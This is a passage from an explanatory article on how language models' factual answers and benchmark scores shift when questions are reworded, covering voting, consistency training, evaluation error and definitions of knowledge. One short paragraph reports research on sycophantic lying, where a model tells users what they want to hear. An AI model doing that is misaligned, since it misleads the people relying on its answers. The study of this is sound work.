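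But in a few flips, the model was nearly certain of its first answer. When the question was "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), the margin was 8.75, or odds of about 6,000 to 1 in favour of "yes". For "Is pleural fluid present?", the odds were about 2 to 1 in favour of "no". Sadanandan and Behzadan found a component of the model's activations that differed sharply between the two wordings. Removing that difference changed the answer back to "yes" but reversed only 28% of the shift in the margin, so most of the shift in this single case remains unexplained.

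Cues in the wording about what the user wants to hear clearly affect the answer. In Nguyen and Salim's tests, models responded differently to users who were certain of a claim than to users who doubted it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible reason. The training that turns a model into a chatbot moved its internal representation of sycophantic lying (saying what a user wants to hear) further from its representations of other kinds of truth and falsehood.

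This can't explain much of the instability in well-checked paraphrase sets, because a model can't infer from "die" or "pass away" which city the user has in mind. But Faghih and colleagues asked for some paraphrases in a "confident" or "supportive" tone, which might give a slight cue. Comparing flip rates between these and the neutral paraphrases would show whether the tone matters.

### Voting over several wordings

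If rewording mostly adds noise, asking a question in several wordings and taking the most common answer should help, but only when the model is already more likely to give the right answer than any other. Suppose a model answers five wordings independently, with a 60% chance of being right on each. The majority will be right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

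The results of Faghih and colleagues fit this arithmetic. On SimpleQA, where most models are usually wrong, the majority vote was more accurate than the answer to the original wording for only one of 13 models, GPT-4.1, and by 0.1 points. Voting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 19.8% to 16.3%. On TruthfulQA, voting helped four models, hurt seven and made no difference to two.

The original wording may be too favorable a baseline, since benchmark authors choose their words carefully and ordinary users may not. Compared with mean accuracy over all wordings, voting raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.0 points on SimpleQA and 1.4 points on TruthfulQA, but still lowered GPT-4o's by 1.1 points on SimpleQA.

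These figures may understate what voting can do, because the votes are between grades rather than answers. Suppose the correct answer is "Edinburgh", and five wordings produce "Edinburgh" twice and "London", "Glasgow" and "Aberdeen" once each. A vote between grades gives "incorrect" by three to two, even though the most common answer is correct. A real system would compare the answers, which it can do without knowing which one is correct.

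Repeating a question in the same words doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues had their untrained models answer each question 32 times and took the most frequent answer, which brought only marginal gains. The right answer was often among the 32 but was outnumbered by a wrong one.

### Having the model reword the question first

Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several paraphrases of a question and then gives one final answer with all of them in view. They tested this on part of SimpleQA and report that it improved the results of six models out of seven. They base this on the share of correct answers, which leaves out what happened to the wrong ones:

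| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
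| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

For most models, the main effect was on how often they declined to answer. GPT-3.5 went from declining 51.3% of the questions to declining 19.4%, and it gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra right one. Most people would consider that worse, and it happened even though the prompt included two instructions to say when it didn't know.

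GPT-4o, by contrast, declined to answer more often and gave fewer right answers, but its wrong answers fell by more than its right ones. Only GPT-4.1 gave more right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones, and its gain was small, at 2.4 points.

Faghih and colleagues attribute the gains to stored knowledge that the extra wordings helped recover. That may be true of GPT-4.1. For the weaker models, a simpler explanation is that they guessed more often and some guesses were right. Testing a prompt that encourages guessing but includes no paraphrases would help separate the two explanations.

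### Training on paraphrases

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, answer it and check that the answer still fits the restated version. Each question came in its original wording and in two paraphrases, one by Gemini and one by Claude. Choi measured consistency by working out each question's accuracy in the three wordings, taking the standard deviation, and averaging over all questions. His published score is the negative logarithm of that average to base 2. Converted back, so that lower numbers mean steadier results, the figures are:

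| Model | Subject | Accuracy | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.22 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.16 → 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.04 → 0.03 |

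Llama's results became much steadier in both subjects, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by more than five points. Mistral became more accurate in mathematics but slightly less consistent.

At test time, the trained models received a prompt that told them to paraphrase the question before answering, while the untrained models received an ordinary prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the prompt rather than the training.

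Choi also built the test from questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent. If a tester picks a model's most erratic results, almost any change to the model will tend to make them look more normal. Choi didn't select questions this way for Mistral and Qwen, and their consistency improved much less.

### Why agreement alone is a poor target

Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma only to give matching answers to paraphrases. If $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" in two wordings, the training minimised

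$$\tfrac12\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This quantity is zero whenever $p$ and $p'$ are equal, whichever answer they favour. The model learned to say "Yes" to every question about every X-ray. Its answers agreed almost perfectly, and its accuracy fell to chance.

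With open questions, the same kind of training could reinforce errors. Suppose a model answers "London" to three wordings of the Redpath question and "Edinburgh", the right answer, to the fourth, and training rewards each answer by the share of the other three that match it. The reward is two-thirds for "London" and zero for "Edinburgh", so the training would teach the model to answer "London" to all four wordings. It would then pass any test of consistency on this question while always answering it wrongly.

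GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA give a rough idea of how often this might happen. The model answered 25.0% of the questions correctly in every wording and 49.2% in at least one, and the majority vote across wordings was right for 38.4%. If training made every wording follow the majority, about 13% of the questions would go from sometimes right to always right, and about 11% from sometimes right to never right. Mean accuracy would rise by only one point, from 37.4% to 38.4%.

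The remedy is to reward correct answers as well as agreement. When Sadanandan and Behzadan added a term for accuracy, MedGemma's flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while its accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%. On a second set of X-rays, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

Other recent methods also use known answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a way to train systems that look up documents. The training rewards answers for matching both the reference answer and the answers to other paraphrases of the question. *Hallucination-R1* trains one model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but make other models fail. Training on these paraphrases improved accuracy across wordings.

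Nobody can supply reference answers for every fact a user might ask about, so the usefulness of these methods depends on whether their benefits carry over to facts outside the training set. Yang and colleagues found that the gains did extend to new facts in ordinary trivia. On SimpleQA, however, the same kind of training brought no meaningful improvement, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy went from 5.4% to 4.7%.

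## What does the instability do to benchmark scores and rankings?

People use benchmark scores for at least three purposes, and unstable answers affect each one differently:

- **Ranking models.** Wording matters here only if it helps some models more than others.
- **Stating how accurate a model is on the benchmark's own questions, exactly as written.** Rewordings have no bearing on this, although the prompt template and the grader can still shift the score.
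- **Estimating how accurate a model will be on questions as people ask them.** People choose their own words, so a score from one wording may be too high or too low.

Suppose Model X scores 80% and Model Y 75% in the benchmark's wording, but 72% and 67% when ordinary users ask the same questions. The ranking is correct and the scores are accurate for the benchmark's wording, but they overstate the accuracy users should expect by 8 percentage points.

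### Rankings

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They then tested 34 models on the original questions and the paraphrases, keeping the answer options and their order the same. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

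The rankings hardly changed. For each model, the researchers picked a random wording of every question, repeated this 1,000 times, and took the median score. They then compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs switched order, ignoring ties.

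The order of these models was easy to preserve because their average scores ranged from 24% to 87%. But the top five scored 87%, 86%, 85%, 84% and 83%, and a tau for the whole list provides little evidence about whether their order is stable. *Reliability*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, describes an extreme case in which the best models get nearly every question right. The test then provides almost no information about which of them is better, however well it separates strong models from weak ones.

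*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows how easily models with similar scores swap places. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions of the prompt, only 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Yet some models moved by up to seven places, because scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places. The 63% of cases in which Romanou and colleagues found rank changes also include those where only two neighbouring models swapped places.

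Rewording a grader's instructions can also change how models rank. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a grader scored four models under five versions of its instructions. On SQuAD v2, where the grader judged whether answers were correct, the rankings agreed poorly (tau was 0.18), and one Qwen model ranked anywhere from first to fourth. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the order never changed. Tau is a coarse measure with only four models, because swapping two neighboring models lowers it from 1 to 0.67, but a value of 0.18 reflects more than two such swaps.

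A leaderboard's intervals don't always show how uncertain its rankings are. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests 17 models on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's own intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

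### Lower scores on reworded questions

In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, average accuracy fell from about 59% on the original questions to 54% on paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. The researchers conclude that benchmarks may overestimate what models can do.

Scores clearly drop when questions are paraphrased, but bad paraphrases may account for much of the drop. Nobody checked by hand whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Lunardi and colleagues point out that the number of distinct answers grew as paraphrases were added, but this would happen with bad paraphrases too, since adding a wording can never reduce that number. They also found the same average accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases, which shows that the two were about equally hard but not that they kept the original meaning.

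GPT-4o mini, the paraphraser, had instructions to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". This looks risky because HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, consists of unfinished passages that the tested model has to continue, and completing them could change the task.

Bad paraphrases could explain the whole drop of about 5 points if they made up roughly 14% of the paraphrases and each reduced the model to guessing among four options. Accuracy on the bad paraphrases would then fall from 59% to 25%, and $0.14 \times 34 \approx 5$ points. A rate of 14% is plausible, because in *Hallucination-R1* people rejected 17% of a sample of unfiltered paraphrases. But a model would still do better than guessing on many flawed paraphrases, so part of the drop is probably real.

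The scoring method may also have distorted the results. Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable next token as the model's choice. Six models scored 24%, about what guessing would give. One was Google's Gemma 7B, although the slightly newer Gemma 1.1 7B scored 59%. The older model may have been about to write something other than a number.

Rewording questions can raise scores as well as lower them. *Position* (2025) compared original questions with 20 variations of each for seven models on eight tasks, and found systematic differences whose direction depended on the model and the task. Scores also moved in both directions among the models that Faghih and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA. No standard discount can therefore turn a benchmark score into an estimate for everyday questions.

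### Memorised test wording

Public benchmarks often end up in the text that models train on, a problem known as contamination. A model that has memorised a test question and its answer may do well on that exact wording and worse on a paraphrase. This would explain why scores fall when questions are reworded, and would make the original score a poor guide to the model's accuracy in use.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest this explanation because more models did worse on paraphrases of older benchmarks, which have had longer to spread online. But the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six benchmarks, not statistically significant.

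*SPENCE* (2026) looked for a more specific sign of memorisation in questions that ask a model to write a database query. It ranked ten paraphrases of each question by how much their sentence structure differed from the original. Accuracy dropped considerably as the difference grew, as one would expect if models relied on remembered wording. But paraphrases that differ more are also more likely to be awkward or lose a detail, which could lower accuracy too. Running the same test on questions written after a model's training would help separate the two explanations, because the model could not have memorised them.

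*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU questions in three forms: the original, a full paraphrase, and a version that describes the main subject without naming it. The indirect version is a weaker test of memorisation than the paraphrase, because a drop in accuracy could come from having to identify the subject first.

Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase. They are right, but a model could still have a small advantage on the original wording even if many answers change in both directions. A better test is whether a model loses more right answers than it gains when questions are paraphrased. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 gained about as many as it lost.

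Despite this balance, GPT-4.1 may have memorised some of the questions. SimpleQA's writers selected wordings on which OpenAI models had failed at least once, so a related model like GPT-4.1 would tend to do better on paraphrases. This could offset any benefit from having seen the originals.

Paraphrasing a test doesn't remove all contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which paraphrased test questions in the training data raised scores but weren't caught by searches for matching text. A model may also have been trained on the document a question was drawn from. That is hardly cheating on a factual benchmark, since a model that learned from Anne Redpath's biography where she died has the knowledge the question tests.

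### Why more questions don't remove the error

Adding questions can't remove the error that a template or a grader adds to a single model's score, or the advantage it gives one model over another.

Messing calls his account of all these errors total evaluation error. It applies generalizability theory and treats a single grade as a sum of effects. Leaving out temperature and question category, which he also includes, the model is

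$$X_{qwgr}=\mu+\nu_q+\nu_w+\nu_g+\nu_{qw}+\nu_{qg}+\nu_{wg}+\varepsilon_{qwgr}$$

This model adds $g$ for the grader and $r$ for the run to the earlier model of a grade, and $w$ now stands for the wording of the instructions. For example, $\nu_g$ is a grader's overall leniency and $\nu_{qg}$ is its leniency on one question. The last term is whatever remains, including chance.

To predict the error of an average score, the tester divides the variance of each effect by the number of separate draws of it that the average includes, and adds up the results:

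$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}+\frac{\sigma_{qw}^2}{n_qn_w}+\frac{\sigma_{qg}^2}{n_qn_g}+\frac{\sigma_{wg}^2}{n_wn_g}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_qn_wn_gn_r}$$

The terms $\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_{wg}^2$ are not divided by the number of questions, $n_q$, so with one template and one grader they stay at full size even if the test has a million questions.

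The usual standard error leaves them out, so it becomes more misleading as the test grows. Take an invented model with an accuracy of 50%. Templates shift its score with a standard deviation of two points, and so do graders. A tester who uses one of each gets these results:

| Questions | Usual standard error | True standard error | How often the usual 95% interval contains the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
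| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.7 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.9 points | 27% |

The largest test gives the best estimate, but its interval is the least trustworthy.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. He replaced the voters with a single model grader and one version of its instructions, then checked how often the usual 95% interval contained the average over three graders and five versions of the instructions. The interval worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained that average only 78% of the time.

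The effects of paraphrasing individual questions tend to cancel out over a long test, but not if all the questions share a style that ordinary users don't use. A benchmark written entirely in careful, complete sentences could overstate a model's accuracy on hurried messages, and adding more questions in the same style would not reveal the error.

A fixed template also gives developers an opportunity. A developer who tries $K$ set-ups and publishes the best result can expect a gain of about

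$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\times\sigma_{\text{set-up}}$$

where the $Z$'s are independent standard normal variables and $\sigma_{\text{set-up}}$ is the standard deviation between set-ups. For ten set-ups the first factor is about 1.54, so templates with a standard deviation of two points would add about three points to the published score. Messing cites evidence from Singh and colleagues that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best one.

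### What matters most on two benchmarks

Messing estimated how much each source contributes to the variance of an average score. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the tendency of some questions to suit particular models accounted for another 10.5%. All the terms involving the wording of the instructions together accounted for 2.7%. MMLU has an answer key, so there was no grader to add error.

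The results were very different for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also funded the study. AILuminate uses model graders to classify replies to risky requests as safe or unsafe. The study varied the wording of the graders' instructions and kept the replies the same. Differences in the graders' overall leniency made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular replies made up 16.7%. The general effect of wording made up less than 0.5%.

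Messing varied only the instructions, so neither result shows that rewording the questions would have little effect. He also notes that a language model wrote the variants, which may have made them too similar, so his estimates of the effect of wording are probably too low.

The MMLU figure also depends on which templates count as acceptable. Messing excluded a fifth template that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of its replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had included it and marked those replies wrong, the share due to wording would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding it was reasonable, but a tester who used only that template would have had no other scores to reveal the problem.

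### Half of the variance, or 3% of it?

Messing's 2.7% seems to contradict Romanou and colleagues, who report that changes to the input account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. An earlier version of Messing's paper, from April 2026, helps to explain the gap, because it splits up the variance of single answers, as Romanou and colleagues do:

| | What varied | Variance of | Share due to wording |
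|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, added context and paraphrases | Single answers | Up to about half |
| Messing, April version | Instructions | Single answers | About 10% |
| Messing, November version | Instructions, without the faulty template | The average score | 2.7% |

Most of the gap is between the first two rows, and the most likely reason is that they involve different kinds of change. Scattering typos or strings of quotation marks through a question is a more severe change than rewording the instructions. Romanou and colleagues' share also includes chance, which Messing measured separately and estimated at about 20% of the variance of single answers.

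Averaging helps explain the rest. Suppose that half of the variance of single answers comes from lasting differences between questions and half from flips. If a tester uses 200 questions in four wordings each, averaging divides the variance between questions by 200 and the variance from flips by 800. Flips then make up a fifth of the variance of the average. With 15 wordings per question, they would make up a sixteenth.

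With one wording per question, flips would still make up half of the variance, but the variance would be small. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error would be 3.5 points with 200 questions and 1.1 points with 2,000, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel. They can't cancel for someone who asks a single question, so flips' share of the variance in single answers matters more to users, and their share of the variance in the average matters more to readers of a leaderboard.

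### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A score also needs a different margin of error depending on what it is supposed to describe. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on this, known as AI 800-3. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two quantities:

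- **Benchmark accuracy** is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
- **Generalized accuracy** is its accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark because they are similar to those that are.

Suppose a model answers the same 140 of 200 questions correctly on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is also estimated at 70%, but with a 95% interval of about 64% to 76%, because a different set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

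The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the grades by the square root of the number of questions, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, illustrates both with the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each such pair, one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but the results didn't establish that it would be better on similar ones.

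Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. They gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions. They can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of language models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but their results on each question were more consistent for the table problems.

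Generalized accuracy is closer to what users experience, but it doesn't automatically account for how they phrase questions, because a benchmark's questions can at best represent others written in the same way. To estimate accuracy on questions as people ask them, the tester has to sample wordings as well as questions, preferably from real users.

### What a report should contain

Few benchmarks provide this information. Messing examined ten widely used ones, including MMLU, SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena, and none accounted for the wording of the tested model's prompt in its stated uncertainty. Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft of such guidance until the end of March 2026.

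A useful report would start with how many wordings each question had, who or what wrote them, how someone checked their meaning and how many failed the check. It would include the full prompt template and name the model version and the grader. Messing also asks for the temperature, the number of runs and the rule for extracting an answer from a reply.

Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting mean, strict and any-wording accuracy. Strict and any-wording accuracy mean little unless the report also gives the number of wordings. The report should keep the original score, so that readers can compare it with older results, and give a separate figure for declined answers.

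The margin of error should include wording. When each question has its own paraphrases, the calculation is simple:

1. Average the grades for each question over all its wordings.
2. Find the standard deviation of these averages.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of questions, and multiply by 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Several wordings of one question, like repeated runs of it, don't count as independent questions. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the published figures imply a margin of about plus or minus four points for mean accuracy and five for strict accuracy.

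This interval doesn't account for the choice of template or grader. To include those, the tester needs several of each and must add the terms $\sigma_w^2/n_w$ and $\sigma_g^2/n_g$ from Messing's formula. Messing recommends at least three versions of the prompt for estimating the effect of wording. A tester with only one template or one grader can't estimate the corresponding term and should report that the interval leaves it out.

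Variation between repeated runs should be reported separately from variation between wordings. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates "sampling stability", the agreement between runs of the same prompt, from "perturbation stability", the agreement between versions of a prompt that differ in irrelevant details. A reader who sees only a combined figure can't tell whether careful phrasing would make the answers steadier.

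A report that ranks models should give an uncertainty interval for the difference in score between each pair of adjacent models in the ranking, calculated from the same questions in the same wordings. If that interval includes zero, the two models should share a rank.

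## What does the instability say about what a model knows?

A benchmark score covers many questions, but people also want to say that a model knows a particular fact. Suppose a model correctly answers "Edinburgh" to three wordings of the question about Anne Redpath, including "In which city did the painter Anne Redpath die?" It answers "London" to two others: "The painter Anne Redpath's life ended in which city?" and "Which city was the painter Anne Redpath in when she died?" Does the model know where she died?

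One view is that a model doesn't know a fact if rewording the question changes its answer, because anyone who knows a fact can give it however the question is phrased. The city where a painter died, for example, doesn't depend on whether the question uses the word "die". A model that answers correctly only for certain phrasings may have learned little more than which words tend to follow which. A practical argument for the same view is that a user normally asks in one wording and can't tell whether it is one that gets a correct answer.

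Another view is that a single correct answer shows that the model has stored the fact. A model can fail for many reasons, but it is hard to see how it could produce an obscure name or date it had never stored. Similarly, someone who can't recall a name at a party but remembers it on the way home had it in memory all along.

Calderon and colleagues use both standards, but for different things. Let $g(q)$ be the share of right answers over repeated runs of question $q$, leaving out runs that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. For a fact $f$, their definitions are

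$$\text{stored: } \exists q\in E_f,\; g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q\in Q_f,\; g(q)>0.5$$

$E_f$ contains their two tests with Wikipedia's text, and the model needs to pass only one of them. $Q_f$ contains their four questions without that text, and the model has to pass all four. By this standard, the model in the example doesn't know where Redpath died, though it may well have stored the answer.

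It is also possible to treat knowledge as a matter of degree. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, take each wording in turn and look at every pair of a right and a wrong answer. They count the share of pairs in which the model scores the right answer higher, then average over the wordings. Suppose the candidates are Edinburgh, London, Glasgow and Aberdeen. If Edinburgh ranks first in three wordings and second in the other two, the model's degree of knowledge is

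$$\tfrac15\left(1+1+1+\tfrac23+\tfrac23\right)=0.87$$

This is well above the 60% of wordings that it answers correctly, because a close second earns most of the credit.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a good argument for treating belief as a matter of degree. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but they are coherent enough that it is useful to talk about what people believe. However, a score averaged over wordings hides the pattern of failures. A model that fails on a random 40% of wordings gets the same score as one that fails on exactly the 40% that are informal, but only the second has a pattern users can act on.

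### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) review five definitions from philosophy and work out what each could mean for a language model. All five require the fact to be true, and the table applies them to the example:

| Knowledge is ... | Does the model know where Redpath died? |
|---|---|
| a true belief that fits with one's other beliefs (Crispin Sartwell) | No, if "London" expresses a second belief. Yes, if it is only a slip. |
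| a true belief with a justification | Only if the model has a good basis for "Edinburgh". |
| a basic mental state that can't be broken down into belief and something else (Timothy Williamson) | Its answers can't settle this alone. A tester would need evidence of a state that differs from merely holding a true belief. |
| a true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as caring about the truth (Linda Zagzebski) | Not if it says "Edinburgh" because that sounds right for a Scottish painter. |
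| a true belief that supports correct predictions (J. L. Austin) | Doubtful, given two failures in five. Related questions, such as which country she died in, would also count. |

Only the first and last of these rely much on the five answers. The others depend on where the answer "Edinburgh" came from, which rewording the question can't reveal.

The second definition, which is the best known, has three conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*: the claim is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. It is hard to say what a justification would be for a model, because an explanation it writes on request may have nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

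Models also use bad reasons. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o science questions along with explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. Accuracy rose from 73% without an explanation to 88%, not far below the 92% it reached with sound evidence. The bad explanations contained the answer, so the rise isn't surprising, but a right answer with an explanation attached doesn't show that the model had a good reason for it.

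### Could the model easily have been wrong?

A justified true belief can still be true by luck. Bertrand Russell's example is someone who looks at a clock at noon and sees that it shows noon, not knowing that it stopped twelve hours earlier. Several philosophers therefore add a requirement for knowledge, called safety, that the person could not easily have been wrong. The person in Russell's example doesn't know that it is noon, because looking at the clock a few minutes earlier would have misled them.

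Whether a different wording counts as a way the model could easily have been wrong depends on how narrowly we describe its method. If the method is "answering questions about where Redpath died", the model gave a false answer in two cases out of five, and its right answers are unsafe. If the method is "continuing this exact string of words", the other wordings are irrelevant. But with greedy decoding, the model always continues the same string in the same way, so under this narrow description almost any right answer would be safe, even a lucky guess, and the safety requirement would rule out almost nothing.

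The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes a case that suggests a compromise. Someone looks at a pencil on a desk and slowly walks backwards until it is a blur. Their mistakes from far away shouldn't count against what they know beside the desk, so Williamson treats the near and distant views as different methods. However, he does count errors made by a very similar method, such as looking from half a step further back. Asking a model "In which city did Anne Redpath join the choir invisible?" is like looking from across the room, so a wrong answer shouldn't count against what the model knows. "Which city was the painter Anne Redpath in when she died?" is only a small change from the plain wording, so the wrong answer "London" does count.

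Philosophers also disagree about how much error is compatible with knowledge. Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no errors in any similar case. Duncan Pritchard allows no errors in the most similar cases but a few in somewhat less similar ones. By his standard, a model could know a fact and still fail on an occasional odd wording. The model in the example would not count as knowing the fact, because one of the questions it gets wrong is worded in an ordinary way.

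A person can know something even if they could easily have formed no belief about it. For example, someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if they could easily have been looking the other way. So if the model had answered "I don't know" to the two difficult wordings, its three right answers could still be safe. Strict accuracy scores a declined answer the same as a false one, which is one more reason to report them separately.

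A model can also answer one question correctly in every wording but get similar questions wrong. For example, a model that answers "Edinburgh" whenever it is asked where a Scottish painter died is right about Redpath in every wording, but only because she happened to die there. In a similar case from the encyclopedia, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card says that oranges are fruits, and the next says that America is a province of Australia. On Williamson's stricter formulations, Pat doesn't know that oranges are fruits, because the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else. A test of knowledge therefore needs questions about other Scottish painters, including some who died outside Edinburgh, as well as more wordings of the question about Redpath.

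We can't decide these cases just by applying safety. Williamson himself says that our judgment about which cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows.

### The number of wordings

A more mundane problem with requiring success in every wording, or in only one, is that the result depends on the number of wordings, as it does for strict and any-wording accuracy. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right in each wording, and the wordings are independent, it is right at least once in $k$ wordings with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ and right every time with probability $p^k$. Compare a guesser that has a one-in-four chance with a strong model that is right 95% of the time:

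| Wordings tested | Guesser right at least once | Strong model right every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 95% |
| 2 | 44% | 90% |
| 5 | 76% | 77% |
| 10 | 94% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 36% |

With five wordings, the guesser would appear to have stored about three-quarters of the facts. With ten, the strong model would appear to know only 60% of them. The guesser's mean accuracy stays at 25% and the strong model's at 95%, regardless of the number of wordings.

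Answers to real wordings of a question aren't independent. A model that gives the answer "London" for one wording is likely to give it for most others, so both columns would normally change more slowly than they do here.

Two tests with different numbers of wordings can be compared after a small calculation. If a model is right in $c$ of $n$ wordings, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them would contain only right answers, or at least one, is

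$$\text{all right}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\qquad\qquad \text{at least one right}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a model answers a question correctly under three of five wordings, a test using two of those wordings, chosen at random, would find both answers right 30% of the time and at least one right 90% of the time. Averaging such figures over all questions shows what a test with ten wordings would have reported if it had used only two.

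### Allowing for guesses

Exams with multiple-choice questions have a traditional correction for guessing. If $p$ is the share of right answers and $g$ the chance of guessing correctly, the corrected share is

$$\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

If three in five answers are right and a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, the formula gives $(0.60-0.25)/0.75=0.47$. It assumes that anyone who doesn't know the answer picks an option at random.

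Free answers have no list of options, so $g$ is unknown, and it varies between questions. "Edinburgh" is a good guess for any Scottish painter, but the winner of an obscure award is hard to guess. One way to estimate $g$ is to ask the same question about invented Scottish painters and count how often the model says "Edinburgh". This estimate may be too low, because a model may decline to answer more often when it doesn't recognise a name.

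Guessing could also explain some results. A model that guessed with a one-in-four chance of being right would answer at least three of five independent wordings correctly about 10% of the time. If it guessed on every fact in a test of 1,000, about 100 would look at least as well known as Redpath's place of death.

Now suppose that half of the facts are ones the model knows, with a 95% chance of being right in each wording, and that it guesses the other half. The chance that it knows a fact it got right in three wordings of five is

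$$\frac{0.95^3\times0.05^2}{0.95^3\times0.05^2+0.25^3\times0.75^2}=0.20$$

So the model is more likely to have guessed, even though most of its answers were right. With four right answers out of five, the chance that it knows the fact rises to 93%.

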